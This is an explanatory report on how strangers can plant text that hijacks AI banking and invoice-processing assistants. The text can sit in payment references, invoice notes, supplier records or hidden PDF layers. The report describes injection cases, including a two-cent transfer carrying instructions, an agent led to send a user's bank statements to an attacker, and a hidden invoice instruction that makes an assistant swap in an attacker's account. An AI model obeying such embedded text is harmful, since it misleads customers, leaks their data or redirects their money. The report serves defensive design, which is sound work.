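# Third-party text in payment, invoice and bank data as a way to hijack AI assistants

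## How an AI assistant comes to read text written by strangers

A bank transfer usually carries a few words from the payer to the recipient, and an invoice carries whatever text the supplier chose to put on it. For decades, people read this text and accounting software searched it for invoice numbers. Now AI assistants offered by banks and software companies read it too. These assistants answer questions about a customer's money using a large language model, which is software that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Some assistants, called agents, can also act, for example by adding a payee or sending a payment.

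Anyone who knows an account number can add text to its owner's bank records by sending a one-cent transfer with a message. A person who finds an odd message on a statement can ignore it, but a language model may take it for an instruction.

### From the payer's form to the model

When a tenant pays her rent by euro transfer, she enters the landlord's name, his account number and the amount in her bank's app. In the field for the payment reference, formally called remittance information, she types "Rent March". This is a free-text field, meaning that it accepts ordinary words. Once the payment arrives, her words are in the landlord's records. The field is therefore third-party-writable, meaning that an outsider sets its content, and that outsider could be anyone who has the landlord's account number.

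The ten characters reach the landlord's statement exactly as the tenant typed them, because the banks must pass them on unchanged. The European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Rulebook 2025 Version 1.0* (2024) sets the terms for ordinary euro transfers across Europe and allows up to 140 characters of unstructured text. The tenant's bank and any intermediary must forward that text "in full and without alteration", and the landlord's bank must deliver it to him in the same form. Article 58 of the EU's payment services directive (2015) also requires the recipient's bank to pass on any information that came with the payment. These rules exist for bookkeeping. A landlord with forty tenants matches payments to debts by the reference, and a bank that trimmed or rewrote it would break the match.

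From there they can reach an assistant by two routes. A bank's own assistant can look them up in the bank's systems. An outside app, such as a budgeting tool, has to request them from the bank. In the UK, Open Banking UK's *Transactions* specifies what the bank returns. Some fields in each record have a strict format: the currency is three capital letters, and the amount is a string of digits with at most five after the decimal point. But the transaction narrative, the natural place for a payer's reference, is "unstructured text" of up to 500 characters. The bank releases the narrative only if the customer has given the app permission to read transactions in detail. That permission controls who may see the landlord's data, whoever wrote it.

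A landlord asks his assistant whether the March rent has come in. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop such assistants follow. The model starts with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It produces a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out, in this case a search of recent transactions. The software adds the result to the context, which is all the text the model can use to produce an answer. The model then either replies or makes another tool call.

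The system has reason to trust the people who wrote the instructions and the question, but not whoever wrote the text in the search results. All of it goes into the same context, with markers to show which part is which. The payment reference "Rent March" now appears a little below the developer's instructions. In this case nothing goes wrong, and the assistant reports that the rent has arrived.

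### Data and instructions in one stream

SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old, exploits a similar problem. Someone enters database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database never interprets the input as a command, whatever it contains.

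David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 for security professionals who, in his experience, kept comparing the two attacks. He warns against expecting the cure for SQL injection to work on language models. A model does not separate commands from other text. The developer's rules, the landlord's question and the tenant's reference all enter as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model uses all of them in the same way to predict the next token.

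Developers label the parts of a model's input, and the labels help. But *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practices that "do not create a hard security boundary". *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) cites earlier work in which such labels failed to constrain what models did. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes research on training models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, and acknowledges that the problem is hard and still unsolved. Training gives a model a tendency to respect the labels, which is weaker than the rule a database follows.

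*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, unless something enforces a separation between control and data. A transformer first converts each token of text into a vector, a list of numbers. The proof relies on the fact that instructions and data go through the same conversion into the same space, and afterwards nothing marks a vector as one or the other.

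The result rules out only a guarantee. Experiments are still needed to measure how often attacks succeed against a given model, and the proof would not cover an architecture that enforced the separation.

Indirect prompt injection is text that someone places in data that a model later reads and treats as an instruction. It is indirect because the attacker never talks to the assistant, which may be answering an innocent question from the customer. In *Prompt Injection*, an explanation for customers on the website of the Association of German Banks, Dang notes that such instructions are meant for the AI system, not the person using it. The security firm Blue41 showed that a payment reference is enough to carry them, using a €0.02 transfer to a customer of a European bank.

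Willison (2022) named prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and their own test applications.

### The confused deputy

Mistaking data for an instruction matters mainly because the assistant has much more power than the stranger who wrote the text. It can see the landlord's balance and may be able to move his money.

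Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy told a "nearly true story" in 1988 about a compiler, a program that translates code, at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write files in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

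Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. He concluded that the problem arose because the compiler drew authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using. He proposed that users pass the compiler a capability instead of a bare file name. A capability is an object that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it, so a user without that permission would have none to pass.

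An assistant with access to a bank account is a deputy of this sort. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarises the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a hypothetical example. A user asks a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The coordinating agent passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out the restriction that the job was only to read. The finance agent's payment tool has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify who is calling, but it cannot tell that the request began in a stranger's message.

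Unlike Hardy's problem, this one may have no clean fix. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to focus on limiting what a confused model can do. He describes the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This rule is severe for payment records, because almost anyone can send a cent with a reference attached. An assistant that had just read the month's references would keep only the privileges of a random member of the public, so it could not send payments from the landlord's account.

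### A payment agent in use at a bank

*Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of an agent that sends payments for customers of Ryt Bank, a licensed bank in Malaysia. As of October 2025, the agent had more than 50,000 users and handled about 80,000 transactions a month. Customers ask for a transfer in ordinary language instead of filling in a series of screens. One component, running on the bank's own language model, screens the request for abuse. A second works out what the customer wants, and payment requests then go to the payment agent.

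The payment agent extracts five fields:

- the recipient's name
- the recipient's bank
- an account number, or a phone number, personal identification number or business ID in its place
- the amount
- the reference or purpose

A validator checks these against local banking rules, for instance that the bank name is valid and the amount is not zero. If something is missing or ambiguous, the agent asks about it.

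The customer can supply a photographed bill, an invoice or a screenshot of a chat instead of typing the payment details. The system reads the text in the picture with optical character recognition, picks out items such as the amount and the account details, and drafts the transfer. The account number and amount of a real payment can therefore come from text written by a biller or by somebody in a chat.

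The draft payment goes through several checks before any money moves. The bank's back-end systems check the balance, apply transaction limits and screen for money laundering. The customer sees a summary and has to choose Approve, Decline or Edit. Malaysian rules require a second authentication factor, such as a password or a biometric check, for any single transaction above 250 ringgit. For transfers between people, but not payments to merchants, a daily total above 250 ringgit also triggers the requirement. Below the threshold, one confirmation is enough. The same person requests and confirms the payment, so this falls short of dual authorisation, in which one person prepares a payment and another approves it.

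The system also discards its context when a session ends, which should keep the text of one bill out of later conversations. It is harder to judge how the design would handle a hostile bill. In the adversarial tests that Chua and colleagues name, the attacker is the customer, who tries to talk the model out of its rules (a jailbreak) or make the system reveal its prompts. They also report hallucinations (made-up answers) in fewer than 1.5% of cases in the production logs, but that figure covers the model's own errors and is little evidence of how the system handles attacks.

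### Assistants that read and agents that act

Most banks had been more cautious. Chua and colleagues contrast their system with Bank of America's Erica and Capital One's Eno, which at that time answered questions and looked up information but did not start payments. Outside banking, assistants had already begun to act for users as well as answer questions. By November 2025, OpenAI offered an agent in ChatGPT that could shop for its user, pausing for confirmation before it completed a purchase.

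What an attacker can gain depends on the kind of product that reads the text. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists misinformation, data leakage and unsafe automated actions among the results of prompt injection. Through payment data, an attacker could make an assistant give a misleading answer, leak data or take an unauthorised action.

To mislead a customer, the assistant only has to reply. Its answer may contain false information about the account or a recommendation that serves the attacker. In OpenAI's example, a user is looking for a flat, and text in one listing leads the assistant to recommend that flat regardless of what the user asked for. Greshake and colleagues point out that models write in a confident, authoritative tone and that people over-rely on them. A banking app probably makes this worse, because the customer reads the answer under the bank's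 own name, while on a statement the same words would have appeared as a strange message from someone who sent two cents.

In a leak, information reaches someone with no right to it. OpenAI describes a user who asks an agent to deal with the overnight email, and one message leads the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. That agent could not move money, so an assistant's inability to move money is little assurance against leaks. A leak requires some way to get information to an outsider, so an assistant that can only display text to its own customer offers less opportunity for one.

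An unauthorised action is one that an agent takes in the customer's name without the customer asking for it, such as making a payment, adding a payee or changing an account setting. Only an agent can do this kind of harm. It is also the kind against which banks have the oldest defences. Limits, confirmations and approvals apply to a payment no matter who or what requested it, but they do not apply to a misleading answer.

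## What payment rules let a sender write

"Rent March" used ten of the 140 characters available to the tenant. If she had paid through a UK bank or a payment app, she would have had a different character limit and different fields to fill. Payment schemes set most of these limits. A scheme is a set of rules that banks agree to follow so that transfers between them arrive correctly, and the rules can cover details as small as punctuation. They give a good idea of how much a stranger can write in someone else's bank records and who looks at the text on the way.

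### Fields and limits by payment system

SEPA is the Single Euro Payments Area. ISO 20022 is a standard that defines the fields a payment message may contain, and each scheme that uses it decides which to allow. Swift runs the network banks use to exchange cross-border payment messages. Faster Payments handles near-instant transfers in the UK. ACH, the automated clearing house, handles salaries, bills and other routine bank payments in the United States.

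| System | Text an outsider sets | Maximum characters | Permitted characters | Who checks the content | Can the recipient refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEPA credit transfer | Payment reference; payer's name; payee's name as the payer typed it; names of third parties | Reference 140; names 70 | Basic Latin letters, digits, space and ten punctuation marks; more where banks agree | Payer's bank checks the account number and that the order is genuine; no duty to check the wording | Only before the money reaches the account |
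| ISO 20022 message | Names, addresses, references and various optional fields | Names 140; unstructured reference 140; address parts mostly 16 to 70 | Any language | Software checks tags and lengths | The scheme decides |
| Swift cross-border payment | Payment reference; names; addresses | Reference 140 | Mainly Latin letters, digits and punctuation | Swift checks the format; banks screen for sanctions | Depends on the recipient's bank |
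| UK Faster Payments | Payment reference; payer's name | Reference 18 | Letters, digits and some punctuation | Payer's bank supplies the name; the reference is the payer's own | Generally no, but the recipient can send the money back |
| US ACH | Sending company's name; description; optional addendum | Name 16; description 10; addendum 80 | Letters, digits and punctuation | Sender's bank answers for its customer; the operator checks the format | Yes, through the recipient's bank |
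| Card payment | Merchant's name and town | Name 22 to 25 | Letters, digits and some punctuation | The merchant's payment provider | The cardholder can dispute the charge |
| Person-to-person app | Sender's profile name; note | Varies; 280 for a note on Venmo | Almost anything, including emoji | The app company | Usually no, but many apps let users block a sender |

The SEPA and ISO 20022 limits come from the European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Inter-PSP Implementation Guidelines* (2024), a technical manual for banks that lists both. The limits for the other five systems are commonly quoted figures. Individual banks and apps often set tighter limits, so anyone designing around these figures should check the operator's current specification.

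Payment fields vary greatly in how much text they allow. An 18-character field holds about three short words, while a Venmo note can be as long as a short paragraph. A short limit doesn't prove that a field is safe, because how much text it takes to mislead a model has to be tested.

The systems also differ in who can send text at all. Anyone with a bank account can send a euro or sterling transfer to an account number. To put text on a card statement, an outsider has to sign up as a merchant and take a payment on that card. ACH senders are mostly businesses, and each one needs a bank willing to submit its payments. A stranger using a payment app needs a profile there and has to find the recipient's.

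### The 140-character SEPA reference

The payment reference is optional. A payer can fill it with free text or with structured data, which has labelled parts, but not both in one payment. Both have the same length limit. The smallest permitted transfer is €0.01.

Every bank in the scheme must support at least a basic character set of unaccented Latin letters in both cases, the ten digits, the space and the marks / - ? : . , ' +. National communities can also use their own accented letters, and banks can agree on wider sets between themselves. The European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025) repeats a stricter rule for "references, identifications and identifiers", which must stay within the basic set, may not begin or end with a slash and may not contain two slashes in a row. The council uses "reference" to mean a code that identifies a payment,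 as distinct from remittance information.

These rules keep payments compatible between banks, since a bank in Lisbon may be unable to process Greek letters. A sender can still write ordinary English sentences with the basic character set.

Before sending a payment, the payer's bank checks that the order is genuine, that it contains enough information, and that the account number has a plausible format. The European Payments Council does not require the bank to read the reference. The duty to pass the text on unaltered also applies to clearing systems, which move payments between banks. This duty is subject to the law, so a bank that stops a payment for legal reasons does not break the scheme's rules. That exception does not allow a bank to alter the text merely because it finds the wording odd.

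The rules require some of the text in this field. If a shop trades under a name other than its legal one, the trade name must go in the unstructured reference. The shop's location and the date and time of the purchase can go there too, with a slash after each item. The council's sample entry contains a shop name, a street address, a timestamp and a purchase number, and ends with "Merry Christmas". A developer who kept only the invoice numbers would lose the name by which the customer knows the shop.

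The landlord has little chance to refuse a payment or its text. His bank has three banking days to return a payment that it can't credit, for instance because he has closed the account. It can also return a payment on his orders, but only before the money reaches his account. After that, the rules forbid a return, and to give the money back he must make a new transfer. He probably won't learn of an unexpected cent until it is on his statement, and sending it back doesn't remove the original entry or its text.

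A recall, in which a bank asks for a payment to be undone, can't help him either, because only the payer's bank can start one. The European Payments Council's *SCT Scheme Rulebook Public Consultation Document on 2024 Change Requests* included a proposal to let recipients return money after it had been credited, but the 2025 rulebook keeps the ban.

### Which text a bank ties to an identity

A SEPA payment carries several pieces of text besides the reference. The payer's bank can vouch for some of them and only passes on the rest.

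| SEPA field | Maximum characters | Where the content comes from | Must the recipient's bank make it available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer's name | 70 | Should match the holder of the account | Yes |
| Payer's address | Depends on the format | Usually the bank's own records | No |
| Names of third parties on either side | 70 each | The payer | Yes, except on some older interfaces |
| Payee's name | 70 | The payer | Yes |
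| Payee's address | Depends on the format | The payer | No |
| Payer's own transaction number | 35 | The payer | Yes |
| Purpose | 4 | A published list of codes | Yes, except on some older interfaces |
| Payment reference | 140 | The payer | Yes |

The payer's name has the strongest link to a real person or company. The rulebook says it should reflect the name of the account holder, whose identity the bank checked when it opened the account. For an individual, EU law also requires the payment information to include the name, the account number and one of three things: an address with the country, an official document number with a customer number, or a date and place of birth. To put a sentence of their choice in the name field, a sender would first need an account in that name.

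An identity check of this kind makes a sender traceable, which may deter some attackers and help investigators afterwards. It does not cover the payment's other fields, so a customer whose name and address the bank has verified can still write anything in the reference.

Third-party names are easy to confuse with verified ones. Suppose a father pays his daughter's rent. The bank supplies his name as the payer, and he can enter hers as the "originator reference party", the rulebook's term for the person on whose behalf he pays. Banks don't need this name to carry out the payment, and under the rulebook, naming her does not make her the payer or give her any obligation. The landlord's bank must still pass the name on to him, but may drop it if he receives his data through an interface that does not follow the ISO 20022 format.

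An app that puts both names under one heading, such as "from", would hide the difference between a name the bank vouches for and one the father typed. A person who knows the family might notice the mistake, but a language model can tell the names apart only by the heading, unless the developer also supplies the distinction elsewhere.

The payer also writes the landlord's name. The rulebook defines it as the name "as supplied by the Originator", so the payment record can describe the landlord in whatever words the payer used. Payee verification compares that name with the real account holder's before the payment, but it does not check the reference.

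The payer can also attach his own transaction number, up to 35 characters long. He decides how to construct it, and according to the rulebook, only he can be expected to understand it, but it still reaches the recipient. The purpose field allows much less freedom because it holds a short code from a published list.

### ISO 20022 and structured remittance data

Much of this layout comes from ISO 20022, which has become the common standard for bank payment messages. According to Swift (2026), more than 98% of payment instructions use it. The messages are written in XML, which labels each piece of data with a tag before and after it. One pair of tags encloses the payer's name, another the amount, and another the reference.

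The ISO standard allows 140 characters for a name, where SEPA allows 70, and supports text in any script. It also has optional fields for tax details, instructions to the recipient's bank, and "supplementary data" that fits nowhere else. SEPA's core service uses a subset of the standard. Groups of banks can agree to use additional fields, but a bank outside the group may ignore those fields and not forward their contents, or it may reject the payment. The full list of ISO fields therefore overstates what a stranger can get into a particular customer's records, and the scheme's own list is a better starting point.

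Structured remittance data could reduce free text more than any other part of the standard. For example, a landlord can give his tenant a code for the March rent, known as a creditor reference, instead of asking her to write "Rent March". Her bank sends the code in a separate tagged field, and the landlord's accounting software matches it to the debt without interpreting any words.

The European Payments Council recommends a format called RF, in which a code consists of the letters RF, two check digits, and up to 21 letters and digits chosen by the landlord. Software checks the code by moving the first four characters to the end, converting the letters to numbers and dividing the result by 97. The code is well formed if the remainder is 1. This check catches most typing errors, but it cannot show that the landlord issued the code, because the method is public and anyone can calculate check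 digits.

An RF reference leaves little room for prose because it has at most 25 characters and no spaces. SEPA also limits the whole structured field to 140 characters, including tags. The tags and fixed codes around an RF reference take up 97 of those, which leaves 43. The ISO standard allows up to three additional lines of free text beside the structured data, each of up to 140 characters, but a SEPA payment with a creditor reference has almost no space for them.

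A developer who treats everything between structured tags as validated may be relying on a check that nobody made. Creditor references in other formats can hold up to 35 characters. The council only recommends that the payer's bank check a code when the payer enters it, and the recipient's bank has no duty to check it. If the recipient's bank does check the code and it fails, the bank may still pass the payment on.

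The larger gap is that the payer chooses the format. A landlord can ask his tenants to use codes, and most may do so, but the scheme gives him no way to stop a stranger from sending free text. Structured data would let an assistant ignore free text in payments that carry a valid code the landlord issued, but it wouldn't help with payments that arrive without one.

Banks can also opt in to an extension of the scheme that allows longer remittance data, which suits businesses that settle many invoices with one payment. A bank that has not opted in must send back any payment that uses the extension, so outsiders can send the longer text only to accounts at banks that have opted in.

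### Postal addresses in 2025 and 2026

The most prominent change to payment text in these two years concerned addresses. The European Payments Council's *Provision of Addresses under the EPC Payment Schemes* (2024) covers three formats. An unstructured address is written as lines of free text. A structured address has a separate tag for each part, such as the street, building number and postcode, and must include the town and country. The hybrid format, new to SEPA in the 2025 rules, puts the town and country in their own tags and allows some lines of free text for the rest.

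Banks want the change because they screen payments against sanctions lists. When "Havana" appears in a free-text address line, screening software can't easily distinguish the city in Cuba from a street in Denver. Separate tags for town and country let it make that distinction.

Swift's members decided in 2023 to end unstructured addresses in November 2026. SEPA planned to do the same on 22 November, but the European Payments Council later brought the date forward to the 15th. But in August, Swift deferred all the payment changes in its annual update because large parts of the industry in every region still could not meet the requirement. Swift promised news of a revised timetable by December at the latest.

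Danske Bank's customer notice *Payments* (2026), last updated on 17 November, reports that the European Payments Council had followed Swift in postponing the change and that the new dates were still unconfirmed. Some countries kept to earlier plans. Taiwan's system was due to stop supporting the old format on 5 October, the large-value systems of Korea and the Philippines on 14 November, and Malaysia's in February 2027. In the United States, the large-value system Fedwire postponed its whole release by a year, as Federal Reserve Financial Services announced in *Fedwire® Funds Service’s November 2026 release rescheduled to November 2027*.

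Unstructured addresses remained in SEPA and on Swift's network past their planned end date. Free text will still be possible after they are removed, because the hybrid format has no end date and, as Danske Bank tells customers, can include up to two free lines. An example from Swift puts the code for Belgium in a country tag and "Hoogstraat 6" in a free line.

Even a fully structured address consists largely of text. The country is a two-letter code, but the street, department, floor and room can each hold 70 characters. Twelve of the parts, from the department to the district, can together hold 538 characters, almost four times as many as the payment reference. The message format limits the length of a street name but can't verify that the street exists.

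For an assistant that reads a customer's incoming payments, the reform probably matters less than this activity suggests. A SEPA bank does not have to make the payer's or payee's address available to the recipient. Danske Bank also fills in the payer's address from its own records for most payments, so the payer cannot write it. The payer does supply the payee's address, but it is optional in most SEPA payments. The remaining free-text lines would matter if a bank chose to show addresses to its customers or feed them to an assistant.

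Danske Bank says that once the rule takes effect, a SEPA address in the wrong format will be deleted and the payment will go ahead without it. Swift had planned to reject the whole payment at network level. Payment systems can evidently strip or refuse text that breaks a format rule, but the SEPA scheme requires the payment reference to be delivered in full.

The 2025 rules made smaller changes to identity data. To comply with the EU's regulation on transfers of funds, payments can now carry more than one official code for a paying company, including its legal entity identifier, an international registration number. This gives the recipient's bank better evidence of who sent the money. The 2024 consultation also proposed longer names, but the SEPA limit is still 70 characters. The reference field still allows 140 characters of free text.

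### From the bank's records to the assistant

The SEPA rulebook lists the payment data that a bank must make available to the recipient and lets the two agree on how it does so. It has no rules on which of the bank's internal systems may read the data, and it can't show whether a given bank passes a given field to its assistant.

A bank could let an assistant's search tool return the complete record, including third-party names and the payer's own transaction number, which the banking app may never display. The tool could instead return only dates, amounts and payers' names. The bank could also replace each reference with a category such as "rent" before it reaches the assistant, though the software that assigns the category would still have to process text written by a stranger.

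*Banking AI XSS* (2026), a test by the security firm Positive Security, showed that at least one bank's assistant read payment references. For any other product, finding out whether the assistant reads them requires information from the bank or a similar test. The bank would need to say which fields its search tool returns, whether it shortens them, and whether anything in the model's input marks which words came from the payer.

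## What invoices and supplier records let an outsider write

Suppose the landlord orders a new boiler from a heating firm for €4,000. The firm can write far more on its invoice than the 140 characters his tenants get in a payment reference. The invoice is also a request for payment and includes the account to pay.

### From arrival to payment

An invoice may arrive as a PDF by email, through a website where suppliers submit bills, or over Peppol, an international network for exchanging electronic invoices. An email also includes a subject line, a covering message and file names, all written by the sender. Some recipients discard most of this text. E-Rechnung-Bund's *Seven tips for problem-free electronic invoicing with the federal administration* (2025) warns suppliers to German federal bodies that the submission portal does not forward an email's subject or body, so anything relevant must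 go in the invoice itself. An assistant that works from a shared mailbox, however, could read the whole email.

In the next step, data extraction, software picks out the supplier's name, invoice number, dates, amounts and account number. Ordinary software can do this if the invoice is a file of labelled fields. If the invoice is a PDF or a photograph, a company can use a language model, which has to read the notes, payment terms and small print to find those details.

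A bookkeeper or a program then matches the invoice against the purchase order, which is the buyer's record of what it ordered, and often against a record of delivery. The supplier writes the order number and item descriptions used in this step. Software can easily compare prices and quantities, but the heating firm may describe the boiler differently from the purchase order. Language models are good at recognising when two descriptions refer to the same thing, so a company has a reason to give them this text.

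Some invoices have no order to match. OpenPeppol's *Peppol International (PINT) model for Billing*, the specification for invoices on the Peppol network, lets a supplier give a "buyer reference" instead of an order number. The reference can be just the name of the person who ordered the goods.

Even an exact match between an invoice and its purchase order usually doesn't verify the bank account, because the purchase order records only the goods and the price. The account number comes from the invoice or from the buyer's file on the supplier.

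The buyer can then approve the invoice, reject it or dispute part of it. If the person deciding reads an assistant's summary instead of the invoice, the supplier's notes can influence the decision through the summary.

Finally, the buyer's system prepares a payment. The invoice can include the reference the supplier wants on the payment, so the heating firm's words may end up in the landlord's own outgoing payments. An assistant that reads those payments later might mistake the firm's words for the landlord's.

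### Supplier records

Before paying a new supplier, many companies ask it to fill in a registration form. Typical fields are the legal name, trading name, address, tax number, contact person, bank account and a description of the business. The buyer can check the legal name and tax number against official registers, but it has no register for checking the description, and it relies on the supplier for the contact details.

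Text in a supplier record lasts longer than text in an invoice. Each time the supplier sends a bill, an assistant may retrieve the record, including anything the supplier wrote when it signed up. Some companies also let suppliers edit their own records online. The bank account is the most consequential entry because changing it redirects every later payment that relies on the record.

Registration can also keep strangers out. Landeshauptstadt München's *eRechnung* (2020), the city of Munich's terms for electronic invoicing, offered the service to suppliers that had won a large public contract. They had to give contact details and complete a test, and the city sent the password for their access files by post. These steps tie an invoice to a known company, but they don't check what the company writes in it.

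### Structured fields and free text in EN 16931

*Electronic invoicing* (EN 16931), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), is the European standard for the content of electronic invoices. Public bodies in the EU must be able to process invoices that follow it. The standard gives each piece of information a number with the prefix BT, for "business term". The table shows some of these terms, with definitions and rules from OpenPeppol, whose invoice format follows the standard.

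| Field | Kind of content | What a format check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice date (BT-2) | Date | It is a calendar date in the right format |
| Currency (BT-5) | Code | The code is on a published list |
| Amount due (BT-115) | Number | It agrees with the other amounts |
| Account to be paid (BT-84) | Identifier | It is present if the buyer is to pay by bank transfer |
| Invoice note (BT-22) | Free text | There is only one, except between German organisations |
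| Payment terms (BT-20) | Free text | Little, though Germany has a set syntax for discounts |
| Reason for a discount or charge (BT-97, BT-104) | Free text | Nothing about the wording |
| Note on an invoice line (BT-127) | Free text | Nothing about the wording |
| Item description (BT-154) | Free text | Nothing about the wording |
| Extra legal information about the supplier (BT-33) | Free text | Nothing about the wording |
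| Attached file (BT-125) | File | The file type is on the permitted list |

The date, currency and amount fields can't hold a sentence, and an invoice with prose in one of them fails the format check. A field that passes can still be false. The supplier chooses the account number, for example, and a thief's account number has the same format as the real supplier's.

The Peppol specification defines text as "the actual wording of anything written or printed" and sets no general maximum length, but in practice the recipient's software imposes one. Munich allowed 2,048 characters for each item description, almost fifteen times the length of a SEPA payment reference, and an invoice can have many items. Munich cut off longer descriptions and asked suppliers to put the rest in an attachment.

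Suppliers often use invoice notes to make ordinary requests, so an assistant can't simply treat every request in a note as suspicious. OpenPeppol's sample entry for the invoice note is "Please note our new phone number 33 44 55 66", and its sample for a line note gives a new article number. Both are, in effect, requests to update the buyer's records.

CEN's invoicing standard advises suppliers to use a dedicated field wherever one exists, because unstructured text "cannot be processed automatically and therefore requires human intervention". *Electronic invoicing* (2025), CEN's draft of a revised standard, keeps the same sentence. Human intervention was meant as a drawback, but it also kept a person between the supplier's text and the payment. A language model can now read that text instead.

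The European Commission's *CEN releases new version of the European eInvoicing standard* (2026) reports that CEN approved the revised standard in March 2026. The revision adds fields for early-payment discounts and late-payment penalties, according to *EN 16931, CIUS and PINT*, a guide from the invoicing company eConnect. These fields would give an assistant less reason to read the payment terms as prose. eConnect expected Peppol to adopt the revision in 2026 or 2027 and noted that Peppol's main European format still followed the 2017 version.

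### What a PDF shows and what software extracts

A small heating firm may well send a PDF instead. A PDF contains instructions for drawing a page. The landlord sees the page his viewer draws, but text-extraction software collects the characters stored in the file, including any that the page doesn't show.

The visible page and its extracted text often differ for innocent reasons. Many scanners store recognised text behind the picture of a page so that users can search it. If the scanner misreads an 8 as a 3, the page shows one account number and the extracted text contains another. An attacker can exploit the same gap to give the assistant text that the landlord never sees. If the landlord then opens the invoice to check the assistant's work, he won't find the cause of the error.

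Some electronic invoices contain two versions by design. The German ZUGFeRD format embeds a file of EN 16931 fields in a human-readable PDF. Munich's system used only the embedded fields and archived the visible page, so an official who opened the PDF to check an amount would have seen a version the system had not used. The software vendor STP avoids a mismatch by generating the visible page from the fields, but a recipient can't assume that every sender's software does this.

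Suppliers can also add material in attachments, and E-Rechnung-Bund allows up to 200 per invoice, including PDFs, images and spreadsheets. The Peppol specification lets a supplier link to a document on the web, which leaves the text on a server outside the buyer's control. Munich refused such links.

Under the Peppol rules, a recipient must be able to receive an embedded attachment but does not have to process its contents. An assistant could therefore leave attachments unread without breaking the standard. But an attached timesheet or delivery note may be the only evidence that a charge is correct.

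### Reading an invoice as text or as an image

A model that accepts images can read the page as a person would see it. Berghaus, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing*, compared this method with converting the page to text first, using eight models from OpenAI and Google and three public document collections. They counted a field as correct only if it matched the right answer almost exactly. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model overall.

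| Documents | Fields correct, reading the image | Fields correct, reading converted text |
|---|---|---|
| 500 synthetic invoices | 96.50% | 85.14% |
| 350 scanned invoices | 92.71% | 63.94% |
| 1,000 scanned receipts | 87.46% | 46.54% |

The conversion seems to have caused most of the difference. On the synthetic invoices, all eight models scored about 85% from converted text, which suggests that the converter lost or garbled information that no model could recover. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, was an exception, getting only 45.69% of the fields on those invoices right from the image, against 84.59% from the text. All these models are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

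Account numbers were the least accurately read field in the synthetic invoices, with errors such as a zero read as the letter O. An IBAN, the international format for account numbers, has check digits that catch most mistakes of this kind.

These results favour images for scanned documents, but the test did not include PDFs like the one the heating firm's software produces. Every document in the test was an image, so even the text method began with character recognition. Berghaus and colleagues wanted to include PDFs with stored text but found no suitable collection. Software can copy the account number from such a file without the risk of misreading it.

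The test did not cover security either, since none of the documents was designed to attack the model. Reading the invoice as an image should exclude text that is in the file but not visible on the page. The model could still follow a visible instruction, such as a line of small print that a busy bookkeeper may overlook. A company could read each invoice both as an image and as file text, and send any disagreement to a person. This would take more processing, and poor scans would cause some false alarms.

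### Expense receipts and dispute messages

Employees support expense claims with receipts that a shop or restaurant wrote. The employer normally pays the employee's usual account, so text on the receipt is less able to redirect the money. Hypothetically, it could still lead an assistant to record a false amount or approve a claim that breaks company policy. Given the low scores for scanned receipts, an odd result may also be just a misreading.

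Disputes also produce written arguments. If the landlord contests a €300 call-out charge, under the Peppol process he contacts the firm and asks for a credit note and a new invoice. The firm will probably reply in an ordinary email, arguing that he should pay. Banks receive similar statements from merchants when cardholders contest a payment. An assistant summarising the case has to read both sides' arguments, and one side could hypothetically include instructions to the assistant with its evidence.

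### A wider channel than a payment reference

Length is the most obvious advantage that an invoice gives an attacker, since it can include several notes, a description of every item and whole documents as attachments. German federal bodies accept invoices of up to 10 megabytes by email, according to E-Rechnung-Bund's *Which formal requirements must be observed for the creation of e‑invoices?*

An invoice can be easier to send than a payment, because a PDF invoice requires only an email address, while a payment requires a bank account in the sender's name. Invoice portals that require suppliers to register are stricter.

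A demand for payment would look out of place in a rent reference, but every unpaid invoice contains one. The invoice is also a proper source for the account number, at least when the buyer has none on file, so an assistant told to ignore any account number supplied by an outsider couldn't process a new supplier's first bill.

A legitimate invoice may direct the money to somebody other than the seller. A company that needs cash quickly can sell its unpaid invoices to a finance company called a factor, which then collects the debt. In that case, the Peppol specification calls for a notice in the free-text note, the factor's name as payee and a change of bank account. A text filter that blocked every note about a new payee would block these invoices too. The note alone doesn't prove that the invoice was sold, so the buyer has to confirm the sale in some other way.

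*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for securing AI agents, describes a hypothetical attack on this process. An employee gives an assistant a genuine-looking invoice with a hidden instruction, and the assistant replaces the supplier's account number with the attacker's in the data it extracts. The company uses that data to schedule payments. The assistant doesn't need to be able to send money, because another system acts on its output.

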